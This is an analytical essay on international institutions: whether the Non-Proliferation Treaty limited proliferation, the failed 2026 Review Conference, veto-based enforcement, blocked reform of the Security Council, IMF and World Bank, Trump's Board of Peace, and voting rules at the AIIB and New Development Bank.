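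States kept joining the treaty even though the superpowers' arsenals grew for more than fifteen years after it took effect, which is one reason to doubt that disarmament was the main thing the non-nuclear states wanted in exchange. Many evidently valued their neighbours' restraint, access to technology or good relations with a superpower enough to stay. Resentment over the lack of disarmament has instead made them reluctant to accept new duties. Gibbons reports that Egypt, for example, has refused stricter inspections while arranging Russian and Chinese help with a nuclear power station.

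### Has the treaty limited the spread of weapons?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said the world might have 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. American intelligence later named up to 15 countries with incentives to build the bomb. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined the treaty in 1991.

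The gap between forecast and result does not measure the treaty's effect. Kennedy was warning of a danger, and the intelligence estimate counted motives, which governments may have for years without acting on them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, sets out the sceptics' case that states with little interest in the bomb joined because they gave up nothing by doing so. On that view, the treaty would sort countries by their interest in the bomb without changing what they do.

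A simple comparison of members with non-members could credit the treaty with a difference it did not cause. Suppose the treaty had no effect, countries uninterested in the bomb had a 1 per cent chance of seeking it in any year, and interested countries had a 7 per cent chance. If every uninterested country joined and every interested one stayed out, members would seek the bomb one seventh as often as non-members.

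Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used a country's observable circumstances to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then matched observations, each covering one country in one year, so that members and non-members were otherwise as similar as possible. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. The treaty also seemed to reduce the chance that a country would acquire nuclear weapons.

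Fuhrmann and Lupu's results are stronger than those of earlier work. Of the 13 quantitative studies they reviewed, six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant association. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* argues, governments that want the bomb have good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be very large to reverse their finding. The size of the effect is harder to trust than its direction, because few countries have built weapons and it is uncertain when secret programmes began.

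Inspections under the treaty have documented some cheating but missed other cases. Iraq was a party to the treaty, yet after American-led forces defeated it in 1991, investigators found a hidden programme with a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a bomb, and Iraq may have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA had mainly been checking what governments declared, but it now began to look for what they had left out. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that more than 130 countries have accepted. The agency still largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007, but from 2003 it documented much of Iran's secret programme.

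Alliances may also explain nuclear restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that many non-nuclear countries could do without a bomb if they were sure that a superpower would protect them. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had the industry to build one and hosted American forces. The historian Francis Gavin argues that American pressure and protection together account for much of the restraint since 1945, and that Washington applied them to friends as well as enemies. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, puts more weight on what leaders need to stay in office.

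American pressure has had uneven results. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that when Washington failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, it persuaded them not to test or announce the weapons. That limited the damage, but it also showed that a useful ally could face a lighter penalty. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan important to Washington, Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would set the matter aside for the time being.

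These explanations are more compatible than they appear. An ally can threaten to withdraw protection over a secret weapons programme only if it knows about the programme, and inspections help it find out. Once a state has signed the treaty, other governments can also treat a weapons programme as a broken promise, which makes sanctions easier to justify. The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, though much of its effect depended on powerful states' willingness to act on what inspectors found.

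### The other half of the exchange

The United States and the Soviet Union had between 60,000 and 80,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War, according to an essay by the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev on the International Panel on Fissile Materials website. By 2026 all nine nuclear-armed states together had about 12,000, and Russia and the United States held nearly nine tenths of them. The American and Russian arsenals combined have therefore shrunk by more than four fifths.

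It is debatable whether these reductions fulfill the promise in Article VI. They followed the end of the Cold War and came mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, which had their own reasons to save money and lower the risk of war. Non-nuclear states did not take part in the negotiations. The remaining weapons could still destroy any country, and none of the five nuclear-weapon states has set a date for giving up its arsenal.

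The last of those agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Russian and American arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, according to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026). Russia has offered to respect the old limits for another year. No nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions with each other.

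China is rapidly enlarging its nuclear forces and rejects American proposals for talks among the five recognised nuclear states, arguing that the country with the largest arsenal is trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. The United States has committed to spending $1.7 trillion on modernisation over 30 years, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. France has announced that it will expand its forces too, and President Donald Trump has threatened to resume nuclear testing.

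### What the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995

The treaty originally had a 25-year term. Article X required a conference at the end of that term, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

They received several commitments in return. Selezneva (2025) describes a package of three decisions and a resolution, which supporters called "permanence with accountability". In the decisions, the parties extended the treaty, agreed to strengthen the five-yearly conferences that review it, and adopted principles and objectives on disarmament. The resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an important demand of Arab states because Israel had stayed outside the treaty.

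The nuclear states obtained a permanent rule in exchange for promises they would have to keep later. The principles called for a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year, but it has never entered into force because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The Middle East zone has not been created either.

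Fixed periods would have given the non-nuclear states a recurring chance to demand progress before agreeing to a renewal. But their threat to let the treaty lapse would have been hard to believe, because a lapse would also have freed their neighbours to build weapons. In the two-country example above, both would fall from 3 to 2. States that felt safe from their neighbours could have made the threat more credibly than those that did not, and an alliance between the two groups might have been hard to hold together. The non-nuclear states did give up leverage, but probably less than a simple count of votes suggests.

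Some non-nuclear states later tried to replace the two classes with a single rule. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids every party to possess nuclear weapons, use them or threaten to use them. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have the NATO members that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty removes the formal inequality, but it binds mainly states that had already renounced nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will gradually make these weapons less acceptable, but that effect would take decades to appear and be hard to measure.

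### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. By custom they adopt a final document only by consensus, so any party can veto it, a power that only the five permanent members have in the Security Council. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which it had seized. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document.

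The main obstacle was a clause about Iran. The United States insisted that the document state that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, decided not to put the text to the conference. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this meant neither government had to block the text in public.

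Even an agreed text would have contained little about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, even as they accused each other of building up their forces. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including criticism of larger arsenals and a successor to New START. It also lists the deletion of a principle that directly concerned the 1995 bargain, namely that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

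The five also weakened a proposed reporting requirement. Earlier drafts would have required each to present a report on its nuclear forces and policies for interactive discussion in every review cycle. The final draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". The United States tried to save the paragraphs on reviewing the treaty by having them adopted as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

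The non-nuclear states did win one argument, defeating the American delegation's attempt to remove strong language in support of the test-ban treaty. But even if the document had passed, it would have been a political commitment without legal force.

Opinions differ on how much the failure matters. The treaty's duties continue, inspectors still do their work, and no party left after the conference. The superpowers agreed on a document in 1985, when arsenals were near their peak, so severe rivalry need not prevent one. Elbahtimy rejects the argument that a review can succeed without an agreed outcome, because a treaty's authority depends on governments continuing to invest in it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear states that they were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. The record so far supports the nuclear states' assumption,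 but it comes from a period when they usually acted together against countries that broke the rules.

### Enforcement through a Council of veto holders

The NPT contains no penalties. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the matter to the Security Council, which can order sanctions unless one of the five nuclear-weapon states vetoes them. Each of the five can therefore block sanctions against an ally, or against itself for neglecting Article VI.

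North Korea followed almost exactly the path the State Department analyst had described in 1968. It joined the treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, after inspectors found gaps in its declarations. It suspended that notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. The Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal. It acted in 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then its first bomb.

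For about a decade Russia and China supported further sanctions, though China resisted any that might bring down the North Korean government. From 2018 China called for sanctions relief, and after 2022 Russia bought North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions and investigated violations, though the sanctions themselves stayed in force.

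CSIS doubts the cartel account, in which superpower collusion explains the treaty's success, because the treaty outlived the Cold War and gained members. But the Quincy Institute documents Russian and Chinese cooperation against the Iranian and North Korean programmes long after 1991. If collusion ended only between 2018 and 2022, too little time has passed to show that the treaty can work without it.

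Any permanent member of the Security Council can usually veto sanctions, and the diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran planned for this. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September over Russian and Chinese objections.

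By then the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined nine days later. Both attacked Iran again in February 2026. The United States argued that Iran had denied inspectors access and had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had attacked a non-nuclear party. The United States could veto any UN Security Council resolution condemning the attacks.

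A government might conclude that it is safer to leave the treaty and build a bomb, as North Korea did, than to stay in and enrich uranium, as Iran did. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea could have shelled Seoul long before it had a nuclear weapon, and it borders China, which has protected it. But neither treaty membership nor safeguards prevented attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which weakens one reason for a state that fears attack to accept inspection.

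In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep the panel of experts who would report on violations of the Iran sanctions. Under the 2015 procedure, neither country could veto the sanctions themselves, but keeping the experts required a new resolution, which was subject to the ordinary veto. When the General Assembly debated the veto, China's delegate, Sun Lei, blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, Global Issues reports. The European Union's delegate replied that the need for the experts had grown.

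## Can these rules change when power shifts?

The rules of the Security Council, the IMF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty matched the distribution of power when governments wrote them, between 1944 and 1968. Since then Britain and France have lost their empires, the Soviet Union has broken up, and China has become the world's second-largest economy. All three sets of rules can be amended, but the states they favour can block any change.

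### Who can block an amendment

| | UN Charter, Article 108 | IMF | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two thirds of the General Assembly | 85 per cent of the votes, plus three fifths of the members if the treaty itself is to change | A majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board |
| Further consent | Ratification by two thirds of members, including the P5 | For quotas, consent of each member whose quota changes | Ratification by the same combination of parties |
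| Who can block it alone | Any of the P5 | The United States, or any member if its own quota is to change | Any of the five, or any party on the IAEA's board |
| Whom it binds | All members | All members | Only parties that ratify it |

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a Charter amendment indefinitely by not ratifying it, although it has no veto when the General Assembly votes on the text. The Charter also provides for a conference to review the Charter as a whole. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one at an appropriate time, but it has never done so. Any amendment the conference proposed would still need ratification by all five permanent members.

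IMF members have changed the voting threshold to suit the United States. Amending the Fund's treaty originally required 80 per cent of the votes. As the American share fell towards 20 per cent in the 1970s, members raised the threshold to 85 per cent so that the United States could keep its veto with fewer votes.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. India, which tested its first device too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, could gain that status only through an amendment. The United States wanted closer ties with India and turned instead to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. India gained access to civil nuclear technology, one of the treaty's main benefits, without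 joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

### How the Security Council has changed

UN membership more than doubled between 1945 and 1963, mostly because former colonies joined. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted by 97 to 11 to add four elected seats to the Security Council, raising its size from 11 to 15. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the change, which took effect on 31 August 1965. They probably did so because both sides in the Cold War wanted the new states' support, and because the extra seats left their vetoes intact.

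The 1965 enlargement reduced the permanent members' voting power. Before it, the five needed the support of two of the six elected members, and afterwards they needed four of ten. The elected members' combined power rose from 1.3 to 1.9 per cent on the Shapley-Shubik index and from about 10 to 17 per cent on the Banzhaf index. India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, argued in October 2026 that the enlargement had strengthened the permanent members, because there were now five of them to ten elected members instead of five to six (Press Trust of India, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"*, 2026). He is wrong about the direction of the change, but right that the permanent members lost very little power.

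Two permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment. After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the defeated Nationalist government, by then based in Taiwan, kept China's seat for another 22 years. The Assembly transferred it to Beijing on 25 October 1971, by 76 votes to 35. The United States could not veto the decision, because the Assembly was choosing which government represented an existing member. American diplomats had tried to require a two-thirds majority for the transfer, but lost that vote by 59 to 55.

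In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told the UN Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, and that most of the other former Soviet republics supported this. No member objected, and the General Assembly held no vote. Russia had about half the Soviet Union's population and a collapsing economy, but it inherited the Soviet veto in full. Article 23 of the UN Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members.

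Governments have changed the UN Security Council's permanent membership when they could present the change as a question of who held an existing seat. They have never added or removed a permanent seat.

### Why the Council has no new permanent members

The Assembly set up a working group on Council reform in 1993. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, campaigned for permanent seats, but they could not secure the two-thirds majority they needed in the Assembly and never forced a vote. The present talks, the Intergovernmental Negotiations, began in 2009. Harish complained in the same debate that they had produced no outcome after 17 rounds. Governments have not even agreed on a text to negotiate from.

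Harish blamed a "disguised, de facto veto" for blocking Security Council reform, according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan, insists that the talks proceed by consensus, though the Assembly's 2008 decision to start them asked only for the "widest possible political acceptance". The group has also used procedure to keep a draft from being adopted. Several of its members have a regional rival among the candidates. Pakistan opposes a seat for India, and Italy opposes one for Germany.

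India wants any new permanent member to have a veto for as long as the veto exists. It rejects the proposed compromises, longer terms or permanent seats without a veto, as second-class membership. The African Union has taken a similar position since 2005. It opposes the veto in principle, but as long as others have one, it wants at least two permanent African seats with a veto, as well as more elected seats. *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (Magome, 2026) reports that African presidents at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 repeated the demand for permanent seats. António Guterres, in his last opening address there as Secretary-General, said that Africa's lack of a permanent seat was no longer defensible.

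The permanent members all say they favour some enlargement, but they disagree about who should get the new seats. Britain and France have backed seats for the G4 and for Africa. Russia has supported India and Brazil and opposed more seats for American allies, while China opposes a seat for Japan and gives priority to developing countries, above all African ones. In 2024 the United States proposed two permanent seats for Africa without a veto. None of the five has had to refuse an amendment, because the other members have never agreed on one. The five therefore risk little by supporting enlargement, and nobody can tell which of these positions they would keep if an amendment came to a vote.

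The fairness that India and the African Union ask for would also make decisions harder to reach. If the G4 and two African states joined with a veto, eleven states could each block a decision, not far short of the fifteen on the League of Nations Council at its largest. Giving them seats without a veto would avoid that problem but leave the inequality in place.

*Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* (Wang, 2025), by the head of a Beijing think tank, proposes weakening the veto instead. The Council would consist of the G20 members, including the European and African Unions. Fifteen of its 21 members, together with two thirds of the Assembly, could override a veto by one permanent member, but not a joint veto by two. This change would matter a great deal to Russia and the United States, which often veto alone. But it would require an amendment, so each permanent member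 would have to ratify the loss of its individual veto.

### The IMF's wait for the US Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double its quotas and to move about 6 percentage points of them from over-represented to under-represented countries. China's share of the votes was to rise from just under 4 per cent to about 6, and European countries promised to give up two seats on the Executive Board. American law requires Congress to approve a change in the country's quota, and Congress did not approve this one until December 2015. By then members with more than three quarters of the votes had accepted the amendment on the Board, but it needed 85 per cent, which it could not reach without the United States. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016.

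In return for its consent, Congress also wanted the Fund to abolish the exception that had allowed the Fund to lend so much to Greece in 2010, and the Board did so in January 2016. The holder of a veto over reform can therefore use it to win concessions on other matters, even if it eventually accepts the reform.

The next two reviews left members' quota shares unchanged. The fifteenth, which ended in February 2020, did not change quotas at all. The sixteenth, completed in December 2023, approved a 50 per cent increase in every quota, which would give the Fund more permanent resources without altering anyone's relative power. Even this increase has been slow to take effect. According to the IMF (2025), it requires the consent of members with 85 per cent of the quotas, which again means the United States must agree. In May 2026 the Board gave members another six months to consent, until 15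 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that a month before that deadline Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was still seeking approval from Congress.

Members have postponed the harder question of shares. They had promised to develop possible approaches to a realignment by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair Statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) describes how this became a promise to produce general principles a year later. The IMF (2026) published those principles in April. Under them, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but reform should be gradual and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. Members still have to agree on a new formula, which Bessent has said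 should be the basis for any realignment.

The seventeenth review is due to end in 2028. Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* argues that another failure to realign would badly damage the Fund's credibility, since emerging and developing economies produce 60 per cent of world output but have 40 per cent of the votes. That output figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, the group produces about two fifths of world output, which roughly matches its share of the votes. China is under-represented on either measure. The 2010 reform raised its voting share by a little over 2 percentage points, and China would need about five more increases of that size to match its present share of world output at market rates.

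### The World Bank's stalled reviews

The World Bank reviews its shareholdings every five years. The 2020 review ended without any adjustment, according to the Development Committee (2025), the ministerial body that advises the Bank and the IMF. In a speech to the committee in October 2025, Britain's development minister, Jenny Chapman, asked whether low-income countries could have more votes and called for concrete proposals by the following spring. In spring 2026, the 2025 review also ended without a realignment. There was "not sufficient support", according to an official document quoted in the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026).

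One obstacle is the Bank's rule on new shares. When the Bank raises capital, each member may buy enough of the new shares to keep its existing percentage. A country can increase its percentage only if others choose not to use this right. Vestergaard and Wade argue that these pre-emptive rights let any shareholder veto the dilution of its own share. A country can therefore protect its share even if it lacks the votes to block the capital increase.

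### Do rules change faster where members can go elsewhere?

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that a member unhappy with its share has leverage to change such rules if it can get much the same service elsewhere. The other members must then meet its demands or risk losing its money and participation. In his account, they can ignore a member that has nowhere else to go.

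The quality of the alternatives depends on what an institution does. Some tasks have strong network effects, meaning an institution becomes more useful as more states join. Some also need so much money or expertise that few groups of states could set up a rival. Lipscy expects institutions with such tasks to change slowly, and those with many competitors to change faster.

The IMF and the World Bank make a good comparison because they began together, have nearly the same members and both weight votes by economic size. Many others finance development as the Bank does, including regional banks, national aid agencies and private lenders, but few can do the IMF's work of rescuing a country from a currency crisis, which may take tens of billions of dollars at short notice. Lipscy compared members' shares in each institution with their shares of world output over the decades since the Second World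 War, and found that shares at the Bank followed economic change more closely than shares at the IMF did.

Japan rose faster at the World Bank than at the IMF. It became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but only drew level with Germany in second place at the IMF through a review agreed in 1990. Japan was becoming one of the largest aid donors at the time, and it could put more of that money into its own programmes or the Asian Development Bank, where it already had great influence. The World Bank's other members therefore had good reason to accommodate it.

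The comparison is imperfect because a capital increase at the Bank needs a smaller majority than a quota change at the Fund. Shares might therefore have moved faster at the Bank even if its members had had no better alternatives. Quotas also affect borrowing, which gives members another reason to resist losing them.

China is a harder case for Lipscy's theory. Its own banks lend heavily to developing countries, and it has helped found new multilateral lenders, so it has better alternatives to the World Bank than Japan ever had. Yet its voting share is now slightly smaller at the Bank than at the Fund, and two reviews in a row have changed nothing. A member's threat to go elsewhere works only if the other members want it to stay. In the 1980s the United States wanted money from Japan, an ally, but it now regards China as a rival and wants the Bank to stop lending to it. The theory explains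 what gives a dissatisfied member leverage, but is less able to explain when the favoured states would rather see that member leave.

The Security Council fits the theory more easily. No other body can make sanctions binding on every state or give the same legal authority for the use of force. India and the African Union can threaten to trust the Council less, but they cannot transfer that authority to a competing institution.

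### Why do strong states accept rules at all?

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a state strong enough to write the rules, and often to do without them, might choose to be bound by them. It draws on the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. A victorious state knows that its advantage will fade. Weaker states will resist and may combine against it if it dominates them, but they have less to fear and more reason to cooperate if it accepts rules that limit how it can use its power. The strong state gives up some short-term gains for an order that others accept and that may continue to serve it after it has declined.

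Ikenberry's argument depends on weak states believing that the strong state will restrain itself. Institutions help by making the strong state's behaviour more predictable and giving others a regular say in its decisions. Ikenberry argues that democracies have a further advantage because foreign governments can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them.

Lloyd Gruber is less optimistic about consent. His *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that strong states may have "go-it-alone power", the ability to set up an institution without the others and leave them worse off outside it. Suppose a weak state values the existing situation at 10, joining a proposed institution at 8, and being left out of it at 5. It would vote against the institution if it could, but if the strong states can proceed without it, it will join. It will then be a voluntary member of an institution that has made it worse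 off than before.

One of Gruber's examples is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once Canada had a free-trade agreement with the United States, Mexico risked losing trade and investment to Canada unless it got one too. Mexico's government therefore asked for one, although in Gruber's account it would have preferred that neither Canada nor Mexico had one.

Each argument explains part of the post-war record. American restraint at the IMF, where Washington let its voting share fall while keeping its veto, resembles Ikenberry's bargain. Connally's suggestion at San Francisco that the great powers could form an alliance instead is closer to Gruber's argument. The match is imperfect because the small states had no preferable status quo to return to in 1945. The League had failed and much of the world was still at war.

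The two arguments imply different outcomes when the founding state declines. If members stay because they trust the rules, the institution may outlast the founder's strength, but if they stay because they would be worse off outside, their reason for staying weakens as the founder loses the power to make that true. Neither argument deals much with a leading state that is still strong but has tired of its own rules. Since President Trump returned to office in 2025, the United States has left more than 60 international organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it has stayed in the IMF, the World Bank and the Security Council, where it can block the most important changes alone.

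### The Board of Peace

In 2026 Trump created the Board of Peace, a body with far fewer limits on its leader. It first appeared in an American plan for Gaza in September 2025. On 17 November the Security Council voted 13 to none, with Russia and China abstaining, to endorse the board and authorise it to act in Gaza. But the charter that the American government sent to about 60 leaders in January described a global peace organisation and did not mention Gaza.

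The charter names Trump personally as chairman, with no limit on his term. According to *A Veto You Can't See*, a critical commentary in JURIST, the chairman invites the members, decides whether to renew their three-year terms and designates his own successor. He also appoints and can dismiss the executive board, whose members could remove him only by unanimously finding him incapacitated. He must confirm any amendment, and he has the final say on what the charter means.

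Each member state has one vote, and decisions need a majority as well as the chairman's approval. If all 28 members vote and the chairman counts as a separate voter, his Shapley-Shubik index is 14/29, or about 48 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for a permanent member of the Security Council. The index understates his power because it treats the membership as fixed, when he chooses the members. The members have one check on him, which is that two thirds of them can overrule his decision to expel a state.

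A state that paid more than $1 billion in cash during the first year of the Board's charter would be exempt from the three-year limit on membership, but would get no additional votes. Fortune reports that American officials described the exemption as permanent membership, and said that states could join for free and that the money would go towards rebuilding Gaza. IMF members that contribute more do get more votes, but a formula guides the size of contributions and the members vote on any change.

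Twenty states signed the Board of Peace charter in Davos on 22 January 2026, among them Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Indonesia, Pakistan and Argentina. Kohut, Maślanka and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's Board of Peace*, describe who held back and why. France and Germany were reluctant to weaken the UN or appear subordinate to Washington. Britain would not join a body to which Vladimir Putin had been invited, and the Nordic countries refused while Trump was pressing his claim to Greenland. China, Russia, India and Brazil stayed out, though Putin offered to pay $1 billion from Russian assets frozen in the United States. Hungary and Bulgaria were the only European Union members to sign.

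Most of the states that could refuse did, which is roughly what Ikenberry would expect when a leading state offers no restraint. Gruber's argument also fits, because the Board could do little to make outsiders worse off. The states that joined may have valued good relations with Washington more than a vote that the chairman could override. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was cultivating close ties with Trump, and a Bulgarian diplomat had just received the Board's senior post for Gaza.

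JURIST reports that 28 of the 62 invited states had signed by July 2026. The United States had pledged $10 billion and Gulf states $7 billion, but in June Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, told senators that none of the American money had been transferred. He also said the administration would turn the Board into a non-governmental organisation, which would limit Congress's oversight to the American contribution. The Board's planners had envisaged an international force of 20,000 in Gaza. By July Israel had approved 200 troops for a trial deployment, and Hamas had not disarmed.

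The Board was still active in the autumn. *Former Biden Official With AIPAC Ties Tapped* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in October it appointed a former Biden official to lead its work with Congress. The same month, Senate Democrats published a report on the administration's attempt to redirect $1.25 billion of humanitarian and peacekeeping aid to the Board, according to Erfan's strongly anti-Trump *Trump Tried to FUNNEL $1.25 Billion in Humanitarian Aid* (2026). The Security Council's authorisation for Gaza expires on 31 December 2027. Under its charter, the Board will dissolve the same day unless the chairman renews it by 21 November.

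## Do the institutions founded by rising powers also weight votes by power?

China and other large developing countries began to set up their own institutions partly because reform at the IMF and the World Bank was blocked. Of the four in the table, the three financial institutions tie votes to the money each member commits. The fourth, for cooperation on AI, gives each member one vote.

| | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | New Development Bank (NDB) | BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
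|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | 2015 | 2014 | 2014 | 2026 |
| Members | About 110 | 11 admitted by mid-2025 | 5 | 38 founding members, not all ratified |
| Basis of votes | Mostly capital | Capital, in equal amounts for the five founders | Mostly money promised | One each |
| Largest share of votes | China, 26.6% (2023) | Each founder, about 19% (2023) | China, 39.95% | 1 in 38, if all join |
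| Largest decisions need | Three quarters of votes and two thirds of members | Two thirds of votes and four of the five founders | Consensus | Consensus, or failing that two thirds of those voting |
| Headquarters | Beijing | Shanghai | None | Shanghai |

### A Chinese veto at the AIIB

The AIIB, which lends for infrastructure such as roads and power grids, opened in January 2016. Britain, Germany and France were among its 57 founding members, but the United States and Japan stayed out. Each member gets one vote for each share it holds, and each founding member gets 600 extra votes. Each member also gets an equal part of the basic votes, which make up 12 per cent of all votes under Article 28 of the treaty (as printed in China Daily, 2015).

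The treaty allotted 981,514 shares among the founders, 297,804 of them to China. Adding 600 votes for each founder gives 1,015,714, which has to be 88 per cent of the total, so the total is about 1,154,220. The basic votes then come to 2,430 per member. China had

297,804 + 600 + 2,430 = 300,834 votes,

or 26.06 per cent, although it had put up 30.3 per cent of the capital. The Maldives, with 72 shares, had 3,102 votes. That is only 0.27 per cent, but more than 30 times its share of the capital. Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel, observes that votes depend less on shareholding at the AIIB than at many other development banks.

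China kept its veto despite the concession to small members. The largest decisions, which include choosing the president, lending outside Asia and allocating the bank's income, need three quarters of the votes, and the Center for Global Development pointed out that China's share was just big enough to block them. According to AJOT's *China to hold some veto powers in new Asian bank*, China's vice finance minister, Shi Yaobin, said in 2015 that China had not sought a veto and that its share simply resulted from the initial arrangements. The American veto at the IMF works the same way. Neither treaty names a country with a veto, and each country has about one and a half percentage points more of the vote than it needs to block a decision.

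International Intrigue's *China’s development bank just got a tad bigger* put China's share of the votes at 26.6 per cent around the time of the bank's 2023 annual meeting in Egypt. The treaty makes a large fall unlikely, even as new members join. It originally authorised a million shares. If the bank issued them all, had 110 members and sold none of the extra shares to China, China would still have about 25.5 per cent of the votes. A country as rich as the United States could therefore hardly take a stake to match its economy unless the bank raised more capital. Article 4, in the UK government's copy of the treaty, requires a three-quarters majority for that too, so China can block a capital increase that would end its veto.

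China cannot reject a loan by itself, since loans need only a simple majority. Critics worry more about the bank's management. The directors do not live in Beijing, and the president can approve some projects without them. The AIIB (2026) presents this arrangement as a mark of a modern bank. In January 2026 Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice finance minister, took over as president, which the campaign group Urgewald thinks will bring the bank closer to the Chinese leadership (*AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power*, 2026). Canada suspended its dealings with the bank in 2023, after the bank's head of communications, a Canadian, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank conducted its own review and rejected the charge.

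### Equal founders at the New Development Bank

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS countries, founded the New Development Bank (NDB) to finance infrastructure in developing countries. Each subscribed $10 billion of capital and had to pay in $2 billion of it. China could have paid far more, and reportedly wanted a larger stake, but India insisted on equal shares. China got the headquarters, India got the first president, and the presidency rotates among the five founders.

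No founder has a veto. Admitting a member or raising capital requires two thirds of the votes, including those of four of the five founders, so it takes two founders to block either.

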